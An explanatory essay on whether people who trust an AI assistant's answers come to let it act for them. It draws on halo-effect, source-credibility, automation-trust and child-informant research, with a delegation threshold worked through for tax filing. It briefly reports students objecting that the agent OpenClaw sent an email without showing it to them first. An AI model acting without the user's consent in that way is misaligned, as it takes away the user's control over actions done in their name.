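# How trust in an AI's answers carries over to letting it act

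## What it means to trust an answer and to delegate an action

AI assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, first became popular for answering questions. Many can now also act as agents, using access to a person's email, files or bank account to carry out tasks in several steps and change things in the world. Someone who has found an assistant's answers reliable therefore often has to decide whether to let it send a message or make a payment too. Carry-over, which many papers call spillover, is the effect of trust formed in one use of a system on trust or reliance in another. Psychologists can study whether good answers lead people to delegate actions. Judging whether people should do so also requires evidence of how well systems that answer accurately carry out actions.

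A self-employed translator spends a month asking an AI assistant about her taxes. She asks whether she can deduct part of her rent, how to treat an invoice that a client paid in January for work done in December, and when her next estimated payment is due. She checks several of the answers against the tax authority's guidance, and they match. Then the assistant offers to prepare and file her return.

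The translator's month of questions has taught her something about the assistant's answer accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Filing a return calls for competence in action, which is how reliably the system completes a task made of actions within the limits its user set. The two overlap, since an assistant that misunderstands the rules will usually produce a wrong return. But to file, the assistant also has to find the right documents, notice when one is missing, ask for it instead of guessing, and enter each figure in the right box. During the month of questions, the translator did most of that work herself by choosing what to ask and supplying the facts. *TaxBench*, a test from Columbia University's DAPLab for tax-preparing agents, starts from the same premise, that a useful agent must do more than answer isolated tax questions.

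### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting it, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output or letting it do the task, whatever one's attitude. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people who work with automated systems, concluded that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

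People can also rely on an AI they distrust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews and think-aloud sessions in which students complained that AI hallucinates, reasons shallowly and is bad at mathematics, but relied on it heavily anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Heavy use of an assistant is therefore poor evidence that people trust it. Nor does a high trust score in a survey reliably show that they would let it file a tax return. Mayer and colleagues wanted researchers to measure risk-taking by what people do, but much of the evidence on AI agents consists of ratings and stated preferences.

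Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, also distinguish between how trustworthy a system is and how trustworthy it seems. The translator's assistant has some actual rate of success at filing returns. She has an impression of that rate and some willingness to depend on the assistant, and she then presses the button or doesn't. Calibration is the match between her trust in the system for a task and its reliability at that task. Lee and See also describe functional specificity, which means having different levels of trust for different functions of one system rather than a single level for the whole. If the translator has a single level of trust in her assistant, that level can fit its answers very well but its filing badly.

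This literature uses "delegation" in different senses. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), it covers adopting an answer that an AI proposes, accepting a suggested line of code, or letting the system's output stand without revision, all of which are forms of reliance on an answer. Action delegation means letting an AI carry out steps that change something in the world, such as sending, paying, deleting or booking. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating delegation of a whole task as different from taking advice, and notes that most earlier research kept the human as the decision maker. An experiment with "delegation" in its title may therefore show only that people accept answers.

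### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three perceived qualities. Ability is the set of skills that lets a party have influence within a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the party seems to want to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is that person's perception that the party keeps to principles she finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any of them can undermine trust. To illustrate ability, they give an example close to the tax case, in which a company may trust a technically gifted employee to do analysis but not to make first contact with an important customer.

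They also asked whether trusting a party on one task increases trust in that party on an unrelated task when there is no data about the second task. Their model suggests that judgements of ability may not generalise across dissimilar tasks. This is a theoretical proposition about people in organisations, and it does not specify how dissimilar the tasks must be. Answering a question about deductible rent and entering deductible rent on a form are different tasks, but they are related.

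Benevolence and integrity are hard to apply to software. Some philosophers hold that trusting an AI is a conceptual mistake, because real trust is a response to good will or a sense of commitment. A machine has neither, so they say people can only rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not the philosophers are right. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Lee and See's terms avoid the dispute. They replace ability with performance (what the automation does), integrity with process (how it works), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it).

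A month of correct tax answers is mostly evidence of the assistant's ability to answer questions. The translator has learned little about whether it would stay within her instructions once it had her bank login, because the questions never tested that. Much of what people mean by integrity in an agent is respecting such limits.

### Where answering stops and acting begins

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sorted the work that a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying the choice out. Designers can automate each of them to a different degree. In the translator's case the work divides like this:

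| Function | The assistant answers a question | The assistant files the return |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | She describes her situation; the assistant may look up the rule | The assistant collects invoices and bank records and asks for what is missing |
| Analysing it | The assistant applies the rule to her facts | The assistant computes income, deductions and tax |
| Choosing | The assistant recommends; she decides | The assistant settles which deductions to claim |
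| Carrying out | She fills in the form and sends it | The assistant sends it |

A chatbot's answer covers analysis, some of the gathering, and a recommendation. An agent can cover all four functions, and the largest change is in the last row. If the translator files the return herself, a wrong answer does her little harm until she acts on it, and she can compare it with the official guidance first. If the assistant files it, she may not see the return until the tax office has it.

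Errors also become harder to undo. She can usually amend a return, but the correction takes time and she may still owe a penalty. Other actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file with no backup, can't be reversed. Unlike a bad answer that stays in her chat window, a bad filing also affects other people, including the tax office and, if the couple file jointly, her spouse.

Delegating an action also requires authorisation, which is the user's consent to that particular action and is separate from a belief that the system would do it well. The translator might be confident that the assistant would file her return correctly and still want to see it first, or want to choose for herself between two lawful ways of treating a laptop. Authorisation hardly matters when an assistant only answers, because the user can easily ignore an unwanted answer. People do make this distinction when an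 assistant acts. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found students objecting that the agent OpenClaw had sent an email without showing it to them, though most thought the email adequate or better.

### A threshold for delegating

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981–82), the sociologist James Coleman compared placing trust to placing a bet. In one of his examples, a London banker committed £200,000 over the telephone on a Friday afternoon so that a Norwegian shipowner could get a ship out of a repair yard. The banker knew what he could lose and roughly what he could gain, but he was least sure how likely the shipowner was to repay.

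Let P be the chance that the assistant succeeds, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it fails, with gain and loss both measured against doing the task oneself. The expected value of delegating is P × G − (1 − P) × L. That is positive when P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G, which is how Coleman wrote the rule, and rearranging gives a threshold:

delegate only if P > L/(L + G).

If success brings a gain of 10 and failure a loss of 10, the assistant needs a better than 50% chance of success for acting to be worthwhile. If the loss is 90 instead, it needs a better than 90% chance.

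Trust can therefore rise without changing the decision to delegate. Suppose good answers raise the translator's estimate of P from 60% to 85%. She still refuses to delegate if her threshold is 90%, and she would have delegated all along if it is 50%. In either case, an experimenter who recorded only her decisions would see no effect of the answers, even though her estimate rose by 25 percentage points. She might also start delegating with no more trust than before if she had a chance to correct the return before the deadline, because that would lower L.

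The threshold for delegating also depends on how well the person would do the task alone. A filer who would make the same mistakes herself loses less by delegating, so her threshold is lower. Older research on automation accounted for this by comparing people's trust in the machine with their confidence in their own ability.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) cites the US tax authority's estimate that the average American spends $270 and 13 hours on filing. If the translator values her time at $30 an hour, an assistant that cost nothing and needed no supervision would save her roughly $660, which is the most G could be. L includes the hours she would spend correcting errors and any penalties, which the paper uses to estimate the cost of deploying an automated tax system.

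DAPLab's test of nine models provides estimates of P. Each agent gets an empty tax workbook and a simulated taxpayer, who holds some facts back and answers only the specific question the agent asks. The best model on individual entries, Claude Fable 5.1, filled in 91.9% of the key fields correctly, and its final result was right on 81.8% of returns. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with every key field right, at 64.0%. If P is 64%, delegating is worthwhile only while the loss stays below about 1.8 times the gain, or roughly $1,170 for the translator. If she needs only a correct final result, 81.8% allows a loss of about 4.5 times the gain, close to $3,000. The loss she can accept therefore depends on which of these she counts as success. The 91.9% figure is for individual fields, so she shouldn't take it for the chance that her return is right.

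People can make the same mistake with answers. On Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which gives partial credit for each point an answer gets right, Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 73% and 88% in the four categories it led, but only 49.22% of its answers passed every check. Someone who checks only the main point of each answer could easily overestimate how many are fully correct.

These numbers also go out of date quickly. In July 2025, the best models in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) computed fewer than a third of federal returns correctly, even when given all the necessary information. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but an estimate of P from last year's filing season is probably of little use now.

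James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objected that Coleman's rule treats walking away as the only alternative to trusting, when people can also monitor. Monitoring makes a large difference for agents. With a gain of 10, a loss of 90 and an 80% chance of success, delegating without review has an expected value of 8 − 18, or −10. If the translator reviews each return before it goes out, at a cost of 3, and catches and redoes nine in ten of the bad ones, the expected value becomes 8 − 1.8 − 3, or +3.2, so delegation is worthwhile even though the assistant is no more reliable.

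Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, objected more basically that a single number hides the beliefs and goals that make up trust. The objection has some force here, because good answers may support the belief that the assistant knows tax law without supporting the belief that it will stop where told to. Authorisation also fits the rule badly. One can count an unwanted filing as a loss in L, but most people would probably treat consent as a condition to meet before any weighing starts.

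### Three views of carry-over

The rule does not show how to estimate P for filing from a record of good answers, and there are three competing views of that step. The first is that trust spreads, so a person impressed by an assistant's answers also comes to think well of its other abilities, with little evidence about them. The second is that people judge advice and action separately. They check what a source tells them, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance, and apply other standards when it asks to act for them. The third is that some carry-over is a reasonable inference, because the same system produces the answers and the actions, so success at one is evidence, perhaps weak, about the other.

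They part on four points:

- **Whether beliefs about accuracy move from one task to the next.** If trust spreads, they should move even between tasks with little in common; if people are drawing a reasonable inference, the movement should shrink as the tasks grow less alike.
- **Whether people who trust the answers let the AI act.** Separate judgement predicts a weak link, though the threshold rule means that a weak link could also reflect high stakes.
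- **Whether accuracy in answers predicts competence in action.** This is a fact about AI systems, and it decides how much carry-over is justified.
- **Whether caution about agents lasts with daily use.** Caution that fades without new evidence of competence would look more like unfamiliarity than like a separate standard for action.

No known experiment has varied the accuracy of an assistant's answers and then recorded whether people let it act. The evidence on all four points comes from studies of related questions, some much closer to this one than others.

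## The view that trust in a source spreads from one ability to others

If trust spreads, the translator applies her good impression of her assistant's answers to the new task of filing a return. Her estimate of P for filing comes almost entirely from evidence about answering, because she never works out separately how well the assistant would file.

Extending trust from one ability to others would be an understandable habit. People rarely have good evidence about every ability of the people and machines they deal with, and a single overall impression takes little effort to form. That impression is often roughly right, since someone who is careful with figures is probably careful with forms. But psychologists have found that an overall impression also affects how people judge things they can see for themselves, and that people tend not to notice this.

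### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency of a good impression on one trait to raise judgements of other traits. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after examining the ratings that army officers gave their men. He thought the ratings of different qualities agreed far too closely. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. A correlation is 0 when two ratings are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. This judge's ratings of intelligence correlated .58 with those of leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. It is hard to see why physique should follow intelligence almost as closely as leadership does.

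Another of Thorndike's figures is closer to the translator's case. When several judges rated the same men on general ability as an officer and on flying, the two ratings correlated at .67 on average. Flying is a specialised skill, but the judges seem to have rated it partly by their opinion of the man as an officer.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out in *The Halo Effect* that correlations like these can't prove that a halo exists. The better officers may really have been better pilots. To show that one judgement alters another, an experimenter has to change the first judgement while keeping the thing judged second exactly the same.

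Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students at the University of Michigan a seven-minute videotaped interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic and said he welcomed discussion. In the other he was cold and said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale, students who saw the warm version rated how much they liked him at 5.48 on average, against 3.18 for the cold version. The two groups also rated his looks, mannerisms and accent differently. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The first group split about evenly on his accent, but a large majority of the second disliked it.

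To check whether he had smiled more in the warm interview, Nisbett and Wilson showed both tapes without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. The difference in the main experiment must have come from what he said.

The students did not notice any of this. Nisbett and Wilson asked some of them whether their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings, and most said that it hadn't. They asked others whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold interview said that these had made them like him less, when in fact the influence ran the other way. Most stuck to their denials when the experimenters pressed them afterwards, some heatedly. If the translator's view of her assistant works like this, she can't rule out a halo by asking herself whether she has judged its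 filing on its own merits, because she would sincerely answer that she had.

Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished a weak version of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak version, people use a general impression to fill in traits they know nothing about. In the strong version, the impression changes how they judge traits they have plenty of information about. The instructor experiment supports the strong version, since everyone could see and hear the instructor. The weak version would be enough to make the translator overrate her assistant's filing, because she has never seen it file anything. Under the strong version, she might go on overrating its returns even after reading a few.

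The experiment is still quite different from the translator's case, because the students were reporting what they found appealing, which has no right answer, and nobody measured an ability. Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall that did involve an ability, writing. Male students rated an essay more highly when they believed that an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. They could have judged the writing from the essay alone, since an essay is a fair sample of someone's writing. But their impression spread from the writer's looks, whereas the translator's comes from the assistant's success at a related task. That success is much better evidence about the assistant's filing than a photograph is about someone's writing.

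### Source credibility

Research on persuasion has studied something closer to an assistant's reputation for good answers, called source credibility, which is how believable a communicator seems. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale, who began much of this work, divided credibility into expertise (whether the communicator is in a position to know the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the communicator is likely to tell it).

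In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students short articles on four topics in the news, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Different groups read identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class had rated as trustworthy five days earlier, while others read that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% had rated as trustworthy.

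Hovland and Weiss measured the effect by taking the share of cases in which students moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracting the share in which they moved away. This net change was 23.0% for the credible sources and 6.6% for the less credible ones. Students learned about equally well from both, getting 84.0% and 81.5% of the answers right on a factual quiz, so the difference in influence can't be explained by students skipping the less credible articles. They also tended to find the same article less fair, or its conclusion less justified, when it was attributed to a less credible source. This looks much like a halo effect, since a source's reputation changed how readers judged a text they had just read. The gap in opinion faded over the following month, apparently because students remembered what they had read but no longer connected it with its source. Someone who uses the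 same AI assistant every day is unlikely to lose that connection.

The study didn't test whether credibility spreads from one subject to another, though, because Hovland and Weiss matched their credible sources to the topics. They attributed the article on atomic submarines to Oppenheimer, the one on antihistamines to a medical journal, and the one on the business prospects of movie theatres to *Fortune* magazine. To test for spread, they would have had to put Oppenheimer's name on the article about movie theatres. The results for that article are a small hint that subject matter counts. A movie-gossip columnist, whom only about a fifth of the class trusted, moved opinion slightly more than *Fortune* did (16.7% against 12.9%). Readers may have assumed that she knew about movies, whatever they thought of her honesty. With about 30 readers for each source, the difference may also have been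 chance.

The distinction between expertise and trustworthiness also counts somewhat against the idea that people form a single impression of a source. A student could have thought *Pravda* well informed about submarines and still discounted what it printed. There is more reason to expect honesty than expertise to carry across subjects, because a person who tells the truth about medicine will probably tell the truth about movies too, but may know nothing about them. A month of correct tax answers may persuade the translator that the assistant knows tax law and that it does not mislead her, and she could extend the second belief to more subjects than the first.

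### Political agreement and skill with shapes

*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct test with human sources. The study tested whether people overrate someone's skill at a task because of that person's opinion on something unrelated, even when they have watched the person do the task and will earn more by choosing the right adviser.

The task was to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". Participants believed that they could learn the rule by trial and error, but there was no rule, so on average they were right about half the time. After each guess they saw the answer of one of four sources and learned whether that answer was correct. Between the shapes they said whether they agreed with political statements, and saw what the same source had said. Participants took the sources for people who had done the task earlier. In fact they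 were algorithms, and Marks and colleagues had set their politics and their accuracy independently:

- one agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and was right about 80% of the shapes;
- one agreed on 80% and was right about 50%;
- one agreed on 20% and was right about 80%;
- one agreed on 20% and was right about 50%.

Participants then rated each source's competence with shapes from 0 to 100. In another 120 rounds, they guessed about a new shape, chose which of two sources to hear from, and could then change their guess. Someone with no preference would have chosen each of the four sources 25% of the time. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice; 97 people completed it the first time and 101 the second.

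| Source | Chosen, first experiment | Competence rating, first | Chosen, second experiment | Competence rating, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 33% | 75 | 33% | 72 |
| Like-minded, guessing | 30% | 69 | 27% | 67 |
| Not like-minded, accurate | 24% | 63 | 23% | 62 |
| Not like-minded, guessing | 13% | 56 | 18% | 58 |

Accuracy and politics both had an effect, and politics had the larger effect on the competence ratings. In both experiments, participants thought a like-minded source who was only guessing was better at shapes than an opponent who was right four times out of five. In the first experiment, they chose to hear from the like-minded guesser more often than from the accurate opponent. In the second, that difference was too small to rule out chance. Participants changed their answers more often after a like-minded source disagreed with them than after an opponent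 did. According to Marks and colleagues' statistical analysis, the false belief that like-minded sources were better at shapes accounted for this extra influence and for part of the preference for hearing from them.

This is strong evidence that an impression from one domain can distort judgements of ability in another. The design may account for some of the distortion's size. Participants saw each source answer only 20 shapes before the rating, so they had to distinguish sources that got about 16 right from sources that got about 10, while keeping track of four sources. They also had to pass a test of which sources were more similar to them before they could reach the choice stage, but no test of which were good at shapes. More than a third of those who started the first experiment failed the similarity test, as did nearly half in the second. The results therefore describe people who had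 followed the politics closely and may have paid less attention to accuracy.

In the experiment, the trust that spread also came from agreement, whereas the translator trusts her assistant because it has been right. Marks and colleagues also tested the effect of accuracy, by asking whether being good at the shape task made a source seem more similar to the participant. Overall it did not. Among the like-minded sources, participants rated the accurate one as slightly more similar (81 against 77 in the first experiment, 80 against 76 in the second), but not among the others. Similarity is not an ability, so we can't tell from this whether skill at one task raises judgements of skill at another. It does suggest that accuracy affects people's other judgements of a source less than shared politics does.

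### One faulty gauge among several

Pilots and control-room operators often work with several automated aids at once. Researchers who study automation distinguish two kinds of trust in these aids. An operator with component-specific trust judges each aid separately, while one with system-wide trust has the same level of trust in all of them. Lee and See describe trust that distinguishes between aids in this way as having functional specificity.

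In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), Keller and Rice had 36 participants monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, which participants could follow or ignore, and the two aids differed in reliability. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) gives the reliability levels in Keller and Rice's 2010 article as 100%, 85% and 75%.

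Suppose one aid is always right and another is right 75% of the time. An operator with component-specific trust learns how reliable each aid is and treats it accordingly. An operator who pools her experience treats both as about 88% reliable, so she wastes time checking the perfect aid and follows the other too readily. An experimenter can distinguish these two kinds of trust by comparing how people treat a perfect aid when the other aid is also perfect and when it is faulty. The perfect aid behaves identically in both cases, so if people follow it less when the other is faulty, the other aid's errors have reduced their trust in it.

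Keller and Rice concluded that participants had combined their experience of the two aids into one estimate for the whole system. But the sample was small, and with only two gauges the faulty aid made up half of the system, so pooling was not that unreasonable. Rice and Geels followed up in 2010 with four gauges and three perfect aids for every imperfect one. They dropped the flying task so that participants could focus on the gauges, and varied how much information and feedback people received about the aids. System-wide trust still appeared in almost every condition. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback improved overall performance, but how often people agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide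 pattern.

In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) gave people eight aids, one 70% reliable and the other seven perfect. People trusted the seven perfect aids less when the faulty one missed real problems, and less still when it raised false alarms.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern with imagined failures. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight, and 120 to imagine a trip in a rental car. About half of the flight group read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and about half of the car group read that the low-fuel light had come on with the tank almost full. These people trusted unrelated devices, including the plane's landing gear and the car's antilock brakes, less than the rest of their group did. This loss of trust is easier to defend than the one in the gauge experiments,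 because participants knew nothing else about the plane or the car, and a broken warning light might be a sign of poor maintenance.

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews this research and notes that people usually lost less trust in the reliable aids than in the faulty one. "One level of trust for all" therefore overstates most of these results. People could tell the aids apart to some extent, though the faulty one still reduced their trust in the others. Lee and Moray found an exception in the early 1990s, when people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Trust in the faulty subsystem changed without affecting trust in the other two. Expertise may also help people distinguish between systems. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms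 sheds light on the dynamics* (PsyPost) reports that experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, but most people who use an AI assistant have nothing like a pilot's training with the system they are using.

### One window, one name and one voice

Participants in the gauge experiments judged the aids as a group, even though each aid had its own gauge in its own place on the screen and the experimenters sometimes told people how reliable the aids were or gave them feedback. The translator has less to help her judge the assistant's filing separately from its answers. She asks her tax questions and receives the offer to file in the same chat window, from an assistant with the same name and manner, and she has no separate record of how well it files.

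According to Lopez and colleagues, whether people see a system as one thing or several depends more on how it appears to them than on how its software works. Superficial differences may not be enough to make people see the parts as separate. They describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which one unreliable drone lowered people's trust in three others, whether the four drones looked similar or differed in colour, size and wing shape. Lopez and colleagues suspect that people noticed the differences but still saw each one as just another drone. Separate voices may work better. In their own smart-home experiment, people's trust changed for every room when a shared assistant became unreliable in one, but only for the faulty room when each room had its own voice. A chat assistant usually doesn't give its different abilities separate appearances or voices, so if anything, people should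 be more likely to carry trust from one ability to another than from one gauge to another on a panel.

The conversation itself might add to the effect. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue from earlier research, without running an experiment, that people take a chatbot's fluency and politeness as signs that it is competent and accurate. If they are right, the translator's impression comes partly from the fluent prose and partly from the answers she checked, and an agent that describes its plan for filing in the same prose would benefit from that fluency again.

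### Failure spreads, but does success?

The machine experiments mostly show distrust spreading. When one aid failed, people lost trust in the others. It doesn't follow that the assistant's success at one task will raise the translator's trust in it for another.

If people average their experience of two aids, as Keller and Rice's account holds, a good aid should raise trust in a bad one just as a bad aid lowers trust in a good one. An operator who treats both aids as 88% reliable overestimates the worse one by 13 percentage points. But the later experiments, with four and eight gauges, surrounded a faulty aid with perfect ones and looked for a loss of trust in the perfect ones, where trust had no room to rise.

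Losses of trust may also spread through a different process than gains do. Rice and colleagues tested a dozen or so characteristics of their participants, including age, income and familiarity with automation, to see which predicted a loss of trust in the devices that had not failed. Only how negatively people felt when automated devices fail predicted it in both scenarios, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. If annoyance or alarm causes much of the spread, a run of correct answers may have no equivalent effect, because people expect a machine to work and have little reason to react when it does.

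The experiments with human sources do little to fill this gap, because most of them compared a good impression with a bad one and had no neutral one. Nisbett and Wilson's instructor was either warm or cold, so his warmth may have made his accent more attractive, or his coldness may have made it less attractive. Hovland and Weiss gave every article a source. In Marks and colleagues' experiments, every source either mostly agreed or mostly disagreed with the participant about politics. The like-minded guesser did better than the 25% expected by chance in the first experiment, but not reliably in the second, whereas the guesser with opposing politics fell well below 25% in both. These results fit a penalty for disagreement at least as well as a bonus for agreement.

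Landy and Sigall included a neutral group of students, who saw no photograph of the essay's author. This group gave the good essay 6.6 out of 9, almost the same as the 6.7 from students who saw an attractive author, while those who saw an unattractive author gave it 5.9. The poor essay scored 5.2 with an attractive author and 4.7 without a photograph. So a good impression may also raise judgements, at least of weak work, but the impression in this study was of the author's looks.

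The aids in the gauge experiments only gave advice, and the operator still decided what to do about the gauge. The experiments therefore show trust spreading from one adviser to another, but they don't test whether it spreads from an adviser to a machine that acts. The automation in Lee and Moray's plant carried out tasks, and people trusted each of its three subsystems separately. The lights in Lopez and colleagues' smart home also adjusted themselves, and people cut back only on using the part that had become unreliable, whether the home had one voice or four. Both studies used simple machines, and neither tested a machine that first gave advice and then offered to act on it. But they leave open the possibility that people are more discriminating about what they let a machine do than about how much they say they trust it.

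## The view that people judge advice and action separately

On this view, the translator can believe nearly everything her assistant tells her about tax and still judge its offer to file her return separately. She might ask herself whether she has ever seen it file anything, what it would do about a missing invoice, or whether somebody profits if she says yes. Its good answers about tax don't resolve those questions. People often treat each other this way; someone may take a friend's advice on which car to buy but never let him drive it.

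For people in general to judge advice and action separately, they have to keep track of what a source is good at and apply some further standard before letting it act. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people keep track of abilities, but they know much less about the further standard.

### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposed that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. It compared these with the way people walk down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other enough to walk close together, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without realizing it, and pay more attention when someone looks drunk or aggressive. Similarly, a listener can trust a speaker and still check what she says. The paper supports this idea with research from several fields and offers it as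 a claim to guide further work.

Sperber and colleagues thought that deception, more than incompetence, made vigilance necessary. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things that we don't, so believing them would usually benefit us even if we never checked their competence. But their interests differ from ours, and a speaker who wants to produce some effect on a listener does best to say whatever will produce it, true or not. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them so freely that listening might no longer benefit them. They concluded that vigilance must have evolved together with human communication.

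The psychologist Daniel Gilbert found evidence that people believe first and check later. His participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When they were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues replied that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. If people check more when more depends on the answer, the translator should be warier of an AI's offer to file her tax return than of its remark about filing dates.

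Vigilance towards a source involves judging whether it is competent and whether it is benevolent, meaning willing to share what it knows honestly. Both can vary with the subject and the situation. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Sperber and colleagues thought that trust should ideally depend on the topic, the audience and the circumstances, but that such precision takes mental effort and people often rely on a general impression instead. In one study they cite, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as others did with unlimited time. The theory is therefore compatible with the halo effect.

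Vigilance towards content means checking whether a claim fits with what you already believe. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know medical training takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor. According to Sperber and colleagues, this check takes little effort, because understanding what Lucy said already brings the relevant beliefs to mind.

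Their account also distinguishes assertions from requests, which fits advice and action well. Someone who makes an assertion claims enough authority on the facts to be believed, while someone who makes a request claims enough practical or moral authority for the listener to go along with it. An AI asks for belief when it says "You can deduct part of your rent" and for permission when it says "Shall I file this now?" A listener can easily grant one and refuse the other. But the theory is mostly about when people believe what others tell them, and it doesn't explain how they decide whether to give permission.

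### What children infer from accurate answers

Experiments with young children are some of the best tests of how specific trust is. The experimenter shows a child that one person gives right answers and another gives wrong ones, then finds out what else the child expects of each person.

*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three such experiments with 119 children aged three and four. In the first, as described in *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009), children watched a film in which one stranger named three familiar objects correctly and another named them wrongly. The two then gave different names for objects the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the accurate stranger and to accept her names, but three-year-olds showed no preference. In the third experiment, children who had seen who named things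 correctly also followed that person when the two demonstrated different uses for a new object.

That is carry-over, but only from one kind of knowledge about objects to another. Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011), in *The good, the strong, and the accurate*, tested how much further it goes. Sixty children aged three to five watched videos of two puppets. For half the children, one puppet named four objects correctly while the other made mistakes such as calling a shoe a duck. For the other half, one puppet lifted four boxes and baskets that the other tried and failed to lift. Every child then heard the puppets give different names for a new object, and saw a pair of arms lift a wooden block and said whose they were. The children also predicted how good each puppet would be at five things: naming new objects, lifting, knowing what animals eat, throwing basketballs into a hoop, and sharing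 cookies.

| What the children saw first | Accepted the better puppet's name for the object | Thought the better puppet had lifted the block | Consistently favoured it on the four other predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate and an inaccurate puppet | 73% | 37% | 22% |
| A strong and a weak puppet | 68% | 80% | 67% |

In the first row, the "better" puppet is the accurate one, and in the second it is the strong one. The last column leaves out the ability that the children had already seen. Children expected the strong puppet to be better at all five things, and also rated it smarter and nicer. They expected the accurate puppet to be better only at naming, and didn't even expect it to know more about what animals eat. They called it smarter, but not stronger or nicer.

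With 30 children in each group, Fusaro and colleagues could have missed a small carry-over from accuracy, but the difference between the two groups was too large to attribute to chance. The researchers suggest that children assume any speaker of their language knows the names of ordinary things, so when a puppet calls a shoe a duck, they lose trust in it specifically as a source of words. If so, much of the preference for the accurate puppet may have been distrust of the inaccurate one. The study had no neutral puppet with which to test this.

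Fusaro and colleagues report similar results from Brosseau-Liard and Birch. In a 2010 study, some four-year-olds expected an accurate namer to know more words, but as a group they didn't expect it to know more facts, be more talented or be kinder. Five-year-olds did expect it to know more facts, which seems sensible. In a later experiment, two informants disagreed about what was in a box, and only one had looked inside. Four- and five-year-olds believed the one who had looked, however accurate each had been at naming things. The children could evidently set aside a good record when they had more relevant evidence.

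In other experiments, children were more inclined to assume that someone good at one thing was good in other ways. According to *Selectivity in early prosocial behavior*, by age five children expect someone who gave accurate information to be more likely to share her toys. Fusaro and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which kindergarteners expected a "smart" classmate to be better than a "not very smart" one at answering questions about a book, jumping hurdles and sharing cookies. By eighth grade, children drew finer distinctions between their classmates.

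Hermes, Behne and colleagues, in *Children's selective trust decisions*, found both patterns in one experiment with 75 preschoolers. When one person was strong and the other weak, or one knowledgeable and the other ignorant, children preferred the more able person for every task, including tasks unrelated to that ability. When one person was strong and the other knowledgeable, children chose the strong one for tasks needing strength and the knowledgeable one for tasks needing knowledge.

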